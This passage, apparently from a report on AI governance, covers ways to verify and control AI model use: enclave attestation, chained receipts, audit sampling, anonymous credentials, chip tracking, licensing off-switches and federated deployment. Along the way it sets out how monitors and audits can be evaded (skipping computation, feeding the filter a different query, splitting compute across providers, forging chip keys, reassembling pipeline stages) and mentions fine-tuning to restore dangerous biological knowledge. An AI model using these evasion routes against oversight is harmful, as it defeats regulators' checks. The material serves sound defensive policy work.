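A fingerprint is of little use to outsiders who do not know which software it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) therefore calls for software that anyone can rebuild from public source code into an identical file with the same fingerprint. One honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the list of approved fingerprints must also be current. An old list might still include a version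 with a known fault.

Signed receipts show what happened to the requests they cover, but not whether there were other requests. To make omissions visible, the wrapper can number each receipt and include a hash of the previous one. If someone deletes receipt 500, the numbering has a gap and receipt 501 contains the hash of a missing receipt. The wrapper must also write each receipt before it releases the answer.

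All of this depends on the chip. Song objects that enclaves shift trust to the chipmaker's keys and software, and tie a provider to particular hardware. An owner who extracts the chip's signing key can also sign a log of events that never happened.

### Recomputing a sample

An auditor can also check a provider by repeating some of its work. The provider first commits to a record of its prompts, answers and any random numbers the model used. The auditor then picks a few entries at random, runs the approved model on the same prompts and compares the answers. Because the provider commits before it knows which entries the auditor will pick, it cannot alter only those entries.

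If a fraction f of the answers are false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, checking 300 answers has a 95% chance of exposing it. If only one answer in a million breaks the rules, the same 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a company's frequent violations, but poorly for detecting a single request for a biological weapon.

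Two machines can also produce different outputs from the same model and prompt without any cheating, because computers round the numbers in a model's calculations and adding them in a different order can slightly change the result. If that changes one token, every later token may change too. Methods such as *DiFR* are designed to distinguish these harmless differences from cheating. But the auditor needs the weights and the full prompt, which a hospital or a closed-model company may not want to hand over. Running the auditor's copy in an enclave would hide both, but would again require trusting the chip.

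Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its normal model instead of a whole-number version, commits to a record of the run, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation were correct to within rounding error. But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. Song chose this threshold because common ways of cheating, such as substituting a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the calculation. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving.

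That may be enough for a customer who fears being overcharged. A safety regulator has different worries, because a filter can be the part that matters even when it is a tiny share of the total computation. The first version of Song's system does not cover separate classifiers, though a provider could treat a classifier as its own model, commit to it and prove its computation.

### Entitlement without identity

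People usually have to identify themselves to prove that they may use a model. An anonymous credential lets them prove that they belong to an approved group without giving their names. One of the basic methods is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. The signer signs a message without seeing it, much like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside.

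Suppose a medical board wants to let licensed doctors use a restricted model. Each doctor proves their identity to the board once. The doctor's computer then makes up a serial number, disguises it with a random factor and sends it to the board, which signs the disguised number. The computer removes the disguise, leaving the board's signature on the real serial number. The doctor presents the signed number to the model's operator, who checks the signature and records the number as used so that it works only once.

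In an example with small numbers, the board's public key is the pair 77 and 7, and its secret key is 43. The doctor's serial number is 5 and the random factor is 2.

- The doctor's computer calculates 5 × 2^7 = 640, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 24.
- The board raises 24 to the power of 43, divides by 77 and returns the remainder, 52.
- The doctor's computer divides 52 by the random factor and gets 26, which is the signature.
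- The operator checks that 26^7 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 77. It does.

The board has seen only 24 and 52, so it cannot recognise 5 and 26 later, even if it compares records with the operator. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and take extra steps to prevent forgery.)

More elaborate credentials can prove a single fact about a person, such as nationality. If Americans had held such credentials during the recall of June 2026, Anthropic could have kept serving them Claude Fable 5 without collecting their passports. But someone would first have had to issue the credentials to millions of people.

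Anonymity also makes misuse harder to trace. If an operator cannot link a user's requests, it cannot notice when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, or ban that person. A credential can reduce this problem by giving each user a fixed pseudonym with each operator. The operator can then review all the requests made under a pseudonym and block that pseudonym without learning the user's name. A doctor could still lend the credential to someone else.

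### A hospital and its regulator

Suppose a hospital runs a closed model on its own server, and a regulator requires every query to pass an approved filter. The hospital could show that it complies as follows:

1. The regulator approves a wrapper program that contains the filter and publishes the program's fingerprint. The hospital inspects the source code to make sure the program sends no patient data outside.
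2. The hospital's server loads the program in an enclave. The developer releases the model's decryption key only to this program, so the model cannot answer by another route.
3. A doctor presents an anonymous credential and asks whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. The filter passes the query and the model answers.
4. Before showing the answer, the program writes entry 48,211 in its log. The entry contains the filter's verdict, a hash of the previous entry, and a hash of the query and answer combined with a long random number. The enclave signs it.
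5. At the end of the month, the hospital sends the log to the regulator. The regulator's software checks the signatures, numbering and links, and finds 50,000 entries, of which 49,940 passed the filter and 60 did not.

The regulator now has evidence that the filter checked every query the program handled, without having read any of them. The random number in each entry stops the regulator from identifying queries by hashing likely questions and looking for matches. The hospital keeps the queries and random numbers in its own encrypted storage. If a patient complains about an answer, the hospital can disclose that one exchange and its random number, and the regulator can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the text.

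The log reveals how busy the hospital is. It needs a counter that the hospital cannot reset. The regulator also has to either trust the hospital not to attack the chip or require the server to be in a guarded data centre.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip, but it would have to cover both the filter and the model and show that they received the same hidden query. That would take dozens of times as much computing as an ordinary answer. Proving only the filter might be practical. If the filter used 1% as much computing as the model, a proof at FlashProve's rate would take 70–95% as much as running the model. However, the hospital could then give the filter a harmless query and the model a different one. A sensible compromise would be for the regulator to rely on the enclave's log and demand full proofs for a few entries that it picks after receiving the log.

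### What a valid proof leaves open

An attestation shows that someone followed a rule, but not that the rule was good. The hospital's log shows that the filter passed 49,940 queries, some of which may have been harmful. Similarly, when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, a proof that the safeguards had run could still have been valid.

People can still improve a filter without reading anybody's queries. Outside testers can attack a copy and use the attestation to confirm that hospitals are running the same version. If they find a weakness, the regulator can approve a corrected program and reject the old fingerprint. A sudden rise in blocked queries might also justify an investigation. But testers may miss a trick that a real attacker discovers, and if it works, the log will show only that the query passed. Regulators can therefore enforce a known rule without watching how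 people use the model, but they will have more trouble discovering that the rule has failed.

Attestations also cover only those who take part. The hospital's log would look the same if a doctor ran an open-weight model on a laptop at home, or if the hospital ran a second server in the basement. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models, but they would need to know about all the chips.

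This gap matters most in agreements between rival states, which have strong reasons to hide things from each other. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the tools for checking such an agreement are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification could allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

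### If the signatures fail

Enclave reports, signed logs and anonymous credentials all rely on digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether any attestation system is at risk.

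Someone who could forge a chip's signature could falsely attest that a filter ran, even on a machine that does not exist. Old logs would become doubtful too, because a forger could backdate a false one. Sending the log to the regulator every month gives some protection, because a log forged later would not match the regulator's copy.

Replacing a weak signature scheme may be slow because an AI chip may have its signing key built in, whereas a website can often change its cryptography with a software update. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list the vulnerable kinds of cryptography they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. The newer standards may also need replacing. Anthropic had just published separate research that weakens the mathematics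 behind two of them, though it gives no practical way to break either. A regulator choosing an attestation system should ask how quickly its signatures can be replaced, as well as how strong they are.

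## Controls on computing power

Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. The argument that wide access must mean losing control therefore depends on anyone being able to get the computing power. If governments or chipmakers could decide who has the chips, or what the chips may do, they would keep some control over a model even after its weights had spread. They might also find machines whose software isn't verified by attestation, such as a hospital's second server.

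### Why chips are easier to govern than files

Unlike a file, which anyone can copy in minutes, an AI chip has to be made in a factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings full of machines and a lot of electricity, so people can detect them. Governments can block the sale of chips. Inspectors can also count chips and estimate how many calculations they have done.

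In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better, and only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States made the most advanced processors. All three depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A rule that binds these few companies can therefore cover most of the best chips before they are sold.

Larger training runs are easier to detect. BLOOM, the open model from BigScience, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, which a large office building might use. Inspectors also couldn't use an electricity meter to tell AI training from a climate simulation. A leading developer's data centre, with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, is much harder to hide.

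Ansari rates 20 hardware controls on a four-point scale. "Deployable" controls already exist, at least as working prototypes. "Near-term" controls need engineering but no basic research. Controls in the third category need research and development and have no working prototype, and those in the fourth are speculative. The table lists the ratings for the main proposals.

| Control | What it could see or stop | Readiness, April 2026 |
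|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Heavy use by one provider's customers | Deployable |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Training thresholds with reporting | Large training runs that developers declare | Deployable |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Licences and remote slowdown | Work on a chip whose licence has lapsed | Needs research and development |
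| Embedded off-switches | The same, with a lock that is harder to remove | Needs research and development |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The amount and kind of work a chip does | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of training runs | Runs that one of several governments opposes | Speculative |

Most of the controls that are ready for use count or record things. Controls that could stop a chip from running in somebody else's building do not exist yet.

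### Checks on cloud customers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. These companies already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, would also require the provider to record who owns the customer's business and what the computing is for. A provider that found a violation could suspend the account, as cloud companies already do for other reasons.

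Software can also guess what a customer is doing from patterns of power use and network traffic. In one test, a classifier recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

A customer can avoid an alert by splitting the work. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. An analysis by the research organisation RAND, which Ansari cites, found that this could in theory look like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. One provider could add the jobs together. If the customer spread them over several providers, none would see the total unless they shared their records. (Spreading a training run over many sites makes it slower and harder, though developers are getting better at it.)

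Cloud checks also miss companies that own their chips, and foreign providers that the rules do not bind. In 2023, a US executive order required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The US government has since returned to the subject because Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule concerns Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

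### Training thresholds

Regulators cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so some use the amount of computing in its training as a rough substitute. A common estimate of that amount is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The European Union sets two thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can produce language, or turn text into images or video, generally counts as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its provider then has basic duties, such as documentation. Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 ×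 10^24 operations, so its provider would have only the basic duties.

A regulator can use a computing threshold to identify which developers to question, provided that they report their computing honestly, but the threshold does not stop anybody from training a model. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

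Developers can also stay below a threshold legally. One could train a "teacher" model with more than 10^25 operations, never release it, and use its outputs to train a "student" with fewer operations than the threshold. If the rule counts only the student's own training, the stricter duties don't apply to the model that reaches the public. Another developer could fine-tune a finished model, which typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in the original training.

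A fixed threshold for training compute also becomes less useful over time. The largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months, a rate of about a thousandfold every five years, so more and more models exceed it. Meanwhile, better methods let smaller runs reach abilities that used to require large ones. Raising the threshold exempts harmless models but also some dangerous ones.

### What a 3% gap could hide

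Even a well-run inspection will leave some computing unexplained. Suppose a data centre has to account for a million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) and 3% are missing from its report. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the missing 30,000 hours amount to:

30,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10^22 operations

This is less than half of the EU's lower threshold and about 0.4% of the higher one, which is 10^25 operations. Even the full million hours would provide only a seventh of the higher threshold. A regulator concerned only with secret training of leading models could accept the gap.

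The same percentage gap is a bigger concern in a larger data centre. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million GPU-hours in a year, and 3% of them would provide 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the higher threshold. The owner could get them by leaving 3,000 chips out of the report. An inspector should therefore set the permitted gap as a number of operations instead of a percentage.

The usual estimate for running a finished model is two operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At that rate, the 4.3 × 10^22 missing operations from the smaller site could produce about 216 billion tokens, or more than 200 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

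Altering a model can also take little computing power. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models to restore dangerous biological knowledge, the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. The missing 30,000 GPU-hours would be enough for nearly 900 such attacks. Those models had only 6.9 billion weights, but the same hours would still be enough for about 60 attacks on a model with 100 billion.

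The premise that anyone can get the computing power is therefore false for training a leading model and largely true for running or altering a finished one. Chip controls can limit who makes the next model, but they do little to govern one that people have already downloaded. They also limit how many copies a person can run at once. A fraudster with two chips can't operate 100,000 automated agents. This limit matters for harms that grow with the number of agents, but it offers no protection if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster.

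Governing a model in use also requires information that chips do not provide. *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out 20 ways to govern a model in use and compares them with Ansari's hardware controls. Eight have no close hardware counterpart, and the counterparts of the other twelve can be less precise. For example, a cloud company verifies the identity behind an account, while a model's operator can link an identity to each request.

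### Location checks

Governments that restrict chip exports need to know whether a chip is still in the country for which they approved it. One method is to time the chip's answer to a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that

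distance from the landmark ≤ 150 × *t* kilometres

If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The signature prevents another computer in Singapore from answering for the chip, unless the owner has extracted the chip's key. Attacks on current enclaves suggest that a skilled owner might be able to do so.

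The estimate is rough because signals travel more slowly through real cables and do not take the straightest route. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

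Much of the technology exists. Nvidia's H100 chips already have security hardware that could sign the answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track the AI chips in its own data centres. A study that Ansari cites estimated that a worldwide system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

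The main weakness is that a chip may stop responding because it is broken, in storage, deliberately disconnected from the internet, or smuggled to Shenzhen. The lack of a response doesn't show which, so someone has to check in person. CSET therefore recommends combining a central system of timed messages with physical inspections. It expects this to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

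CSET also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation to run the landmarks. Otherwise, a chipmaker might have to report customers it wants to keep.

### Licences and off-switches

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but the smuggler can still use it. Offline licensing, a scheme from RAND, could make a stolen chip nearly useless. The chip would need a new signed licence from time to time, and without one would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already does something similar by charging customers to unlock features of processors they own.

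Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it may be possible to add licences to existing chips by changing their firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Many chips check firmware for the manufacturer's signature and reject it if the signature is missing. An attacker can sometimes defeat this check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment the check runs.

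An off-switch built into the circuits would be harder to remove. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs this number together with an allowance of use.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer etched into the chip.
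4. It adds the allowance to a counter, which runs down as the chip works.
5. If the counter reaches zero, the block interrupts a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, and the chip stops working properly.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once the designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. The etched key is also permanent, which would be a serious problem if the signature scheme later proved weak.

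Breaking one chip lock does less damage than breaking one enclave that protects weights. A thief who extracts the weights from one machine can share them with anyone, whereas an owner who disables the lock on one chip frees only that chip. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and Ansari argues that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not realistically open and edit thousands one by one. An imperfect lock can therefore still be useful, but it would fail badly if an attacker found a flaw that software could exploit on every chip, or planted a back door at the factory.

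### A guard beside the chip

A simple licence limits how much work a chip does, whatever that work is. In a proposal commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would make it possible to prove more about a chip's work. In a flexHEG, a small computer called the guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip and check its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would detect tampering.

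In the stronger version of the design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip goes through the guarantee processor. One way to do this is to modify the network card. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a processor on the network card can monitor how they are working together and block the data. It could count the operations in a training run and stop the run at a limit. It could also sign a statement that the developer had kept to the limit, without revealing the code or the data. The open-source design would let each side check for back doors, and the rules would change only if enough of the agreed parties approved.

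The kind of enclosure a chip needs depends on whether a country is making a promise about the chip's past or future use. To prove what its chips did last year, a country needs only enclosures that show signs of tampering, so that inspectors would notice if it had opened thousands of them. A promise about next year is harder to secure, because the country could cut the enclosures open when it wanted to break the promise. To prevent this, each enclosure has to disable its chip permanently before an intruder gets through. Ansari compares the standard of visible tampering to nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating visible, and thinks it is the right one for agreements between states.

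Petrie and Aarne hope to keep the extra cost to 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% where the law requires the system. They propose four ways to introduce the system. Building it into new chips would be the most secure and the slowest, while software on the computers that manage existing chips would be the quickest and the easiest to defeat. Retrofitted parts and new firmware fall in between.

### The Chip Security Act

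On 5 December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, through either location or inventory checks. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the sponsors needed one last lawmaker's approval to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, that of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave it on 3 December, his first signal of support according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

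Two other chip bills would go into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips.

The Chip Security Act is quite flexible. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including timed location messages and on-site audits. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed decisions about slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

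Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, criticizes the text for its "periodic" audits and long deadlines. A company could prepare for periodic audits by moving suspicious machines elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice to prevent this kind of preparation. The Commerce Department would have a year to require basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. It would have two years to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them, so those requirements could come as late as the end of 2030.

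In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who has designed chips and co-sponsored the bill. Foster said that in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

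Foster has a stake in this account, but other evidence supports it. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also calls the industry's position a Catch-22, because trade associations want proof that tracking works globally before they will accept a law that would deploy it globally.

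Nvidia weakened the industry's case on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from signal delays and server data. That is a serious trial, although one leading developer may use as many chips to train a single model. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

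It is therefore hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but they may still catch few smugglers. Foster wants to go further with a bill, planned for 2027, that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. His account of Nvidia's view supports only tracking, and the hardware for secure licensing is much less mature than the hardware for location checks.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

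In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to CSET, chips are indisputably being diverted, but the number is unknown.

Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* links to a report that the server maker Supermicro allegedly used fake servers to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips. Together they could do 10^25 operations in about six days at the speed assumed earlier. Smuggled chips can therefore be a small share of all chips sold and still be enough to train a large model.

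Prosecutions are a poor measure of how much smuggling occurs, however, because they count only the smugglers whom investigators caught. An increase may mean more smuggling or better policing. Random inspections would be more informative. If inspectors looked for 1,000 randomly chosen chips and could not find 30 of them, they could estimate that about 3% of all chips were missing. A registry of chips and their owners would make this possible. The House text permits the Commerce Department to keep one, and Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory.

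No American mandate applies to chips that Chinese companies design and make for their own market. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in important areas such as lithography, and another that Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. This disagreement matters less for running models than for training them, since a slower chip can still run downloaded weights.

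Strict controls may also encourage chipmakers elsewhere. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which controls that are too tight speed up a rival's own chip industry, while controls that are too loose let smuggling persist. In July, Chow (2026) reported Beijing's condemnation of the American bills in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A country that worries about American off-switches has a reason to buy Chinese chips when they become good enough. The American and Chinese governments would need an agreement to cover both countries' chips. The flexHEG design is meant for that situation, but it is one of the controls furthest from being ready.

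### Surveillance, abuse and delay

Chip controls collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. This privacy objection is weak against location checks for data-centre chips, since knowing that a chip is near Singapore does not reveal what it is computing. It is stronger against a central record of who computes what, because a rival or a hostile official could learn from cloud records when a company began a large training run. Providers could count computing hours without reading code, and a guarantee processor could check a rule and report only the result. Ansari thinks that such methods help but that stronger verification always means giving up some privacy.

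Off-switches are more dangerous. In June 2026, one letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. An off-switch in the hardware could also stop every other program on the chip, such as a hospital's software for reading scans. A hacker with the licensing key might be able to threaten data centres worldwide. Ansari notes that states that import chips would see the power to disable them remotely as a threat to their sovereignty.

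The usual reply is to require several governments to approve any use of the switch. This would prevent one of them from abusing it alone. But if chips stop working unless the governments renew their licences, a diplomatic quarrel could shut down data centres. If chips keep working unless the governments agree to stop them, one government can protect its own smugglers by refusing. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. For now, tracking chips without the power to disable them, as the Chip Security Act proposes, avoids the worst of this danger.

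Another objection is that millions of existing chips have no such features. Petrie and Aarne reply that the stock of chips grows so fast that old ones soon matter little. They estimate that an old generation stops being useful for developing leading models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Their reply works for training but is weak for running models, because a chip from 2024 will run a downloaded model just as fast in 2030. New firmware or added parts could bring some old chips under control, but only if their owners cooperate, and smugglers will not.

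Adding flexHEG to all the leading designs might take another one to four years, so the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers had begun in December 2026, flexHEG chips would displace the older ones in frontier development some time between August 2030 and late 2034. Some people expect dangerous models sooner, so the best approach is to introduce controls as they become ready, starting with cloud records, inspections and location checks while engineers develop the rest. The slower controls also depend on a few companies still making nearly all the advanced chips when the designs are finished. If Chinese factories catch up first, a mandate on those companies will cover a much smaller share of the world's computing power.

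## Many operators under shared rules

Rules for using AI, like controls on chips, are easiest to enforce while only a few companies have to obey them. If AI spreads to thousands of operators in dozens of countries, a government can no longer call them all to one meeting. The argument that wide access must lead to loss of control depends on the assumption that nobody could hold all these operators to one rule.

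Federated deployment is an attempt to separate wide access from loss of control by running a model through many independent operators, bound by common rules that technology helps to enforce. But people use the word "federated" for several arrangements that protect different things. Suppose nine universities want to share a model. They could train it together while each keeps its own data, or each could host a full copy under a contract with the developer. They could also divide the model so that each runs one part, or lock every copy with a key that several of them must help to rebuild.

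| Arrangement | What each university holds | What it could leak by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training on separate data | Its own data and, usually, the whole model | The whole model |
| Full copies under contract | The whole model | The whole model |
| One model in pieces | One piece | One piece |
| Jointly held keys | A locked copy and a share of the key | Nothing useful until the copy is running |

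### Training on separate data

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the changes to the weights, which the server averages. If three hospitals send changes of +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01 for one weight, the server adds the average, 0.01, and starts another round. The patients' records stay in the hospitals, although an attacker can sometimes learn about the data from the changes. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) explains that few developers train language models this way because frequent synchronisation adds a lot of overhead and the resulting models perform worse.

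FlexOlmo does not use the rounds. Each data owner starts from the same public model, adds a block of new weights, called an expert, beside the existing ones, and trains only the expert while the public weights stay frozen. Because every expert is trained to work with the same public model, the experts can also work with one another when somebody merges them. A small component called a router then chooses which experts process each token.

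Shi and colleagues tested this with seven collections of text that stood in for private data, including news, computer code and mathematics. Their largest model had 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active for each token. Across 31 tasks, merging the experts raised scores by an average of 41% over the public model.

A data owner can later have its expert removed, which also removes the influence of its data without any retraining. This works only on copies whose holders cooperate, because anyone who has downloaded the merged model can keep the expert. Leaving a sensitive expert out of the download would give more control over its use. For example, a developer might publish a general model and keep a virology expert on its own server for vetted laboratories. Shi and colleagues suggest something similar for toxic text, which a researcher might want in a model that detects abuse but not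 in a public chatbot.

### Full copies under contract

A developer can also license finished weights to several independent hosts. The contract can require filters, records and inspections, and the developer can use enclaves to check that each host runs the approved software. Google has a small-scale arrangement of this kind with Cirrascale, which offers Gemini from its own data centres. Each copy runs at full speed without waiting for the others, and customers can switch hosts if theirs closes.

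A host that needs new decryption keys or next year's model from the developer has a reason to follow the rules. The developer has little leverage over a host that plans to leave the business, and none over someone who steals the model.

As with sealed copies, each extra host adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each of nine operators has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy leaks is

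1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61%

If the risk with one operator were 10% (an invented figure), with ten operators it would be 65%. In this arrangement, spreading the model more widely reduces control, even if every host signs the same contract and means to keep it.

### One model in pieces

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers to the next, so operators can split the layers among several machines. Volunteers do this on BigScience's *Petals*, a network that runs open-weight models too large for a home computer. It produces up to six tokens a second with Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and four with Falcon (180 billion). That is fast enough for a chatbot but slow for an agent that has to write thousands of lines of code.

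Anyone can download the full models that Petals runs, so their weights are not secret. If the weights were secret, a thief would need to copy every stage. A patient thief could do this by repeatedly rejoining the network under a new name and copying a different stage each time.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which neighbouring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, a model might have two stages that multiply a number by 6 and then by 5, so it multiplies by 30 overall. The operators change the stages to 12 and 2.5 on Monday and to 3 and 10 on Tuesday, and the model still multiplies by 30 on both days. But a thief who copied the first stage on Monday and the second on Tuesday would have a model that multiplies by 120. The real method uses large random matrices, and the operators delete each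 matrix after using it.

The defence makes a large difference on paper. Suppose a model has seven stages with ten copies of each, and a thief controls 10 of the network's 10,000 machines. If the network reassigned its machines at random 500 times, the thief would have about a 95% chance of holding every stage at some point. For stages whose weights keep changing, Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a matching set as

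(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where T is the number of changes, p the thief's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. Here that is 498 × 0.03^7, or about one in 90 million.

The method also needed few extra resources in tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes to their weights, the models predicted text as well as before. Changing the weights every 30 seconds made the larger model about 3% slower and took about 10% more memory on the AI chip.

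A thief could try to repair a mismatched set by training it further. In tests, this took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. A thief could also compare what a stage produces from the same input on different days. In the example, an input of 1 leaves the first stage as 12 on Monday and as 3 on Tuesday, so the thief knows to divide by four. Long and colleagues argue that attempts to arrange identical inputs are impractical and easy to block. However, they tested their method only in simulations on a single machine, and its security depends on most participants being honest.

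Long and colleagues work at Pluralis Research, a company that wants people who lend their computers to a training run to earn money from the finished model. Nobody would pay for access if every contributor could keep a copy, so the scheme is designed to protect revenue, and it can work against public control. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which might let people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use.

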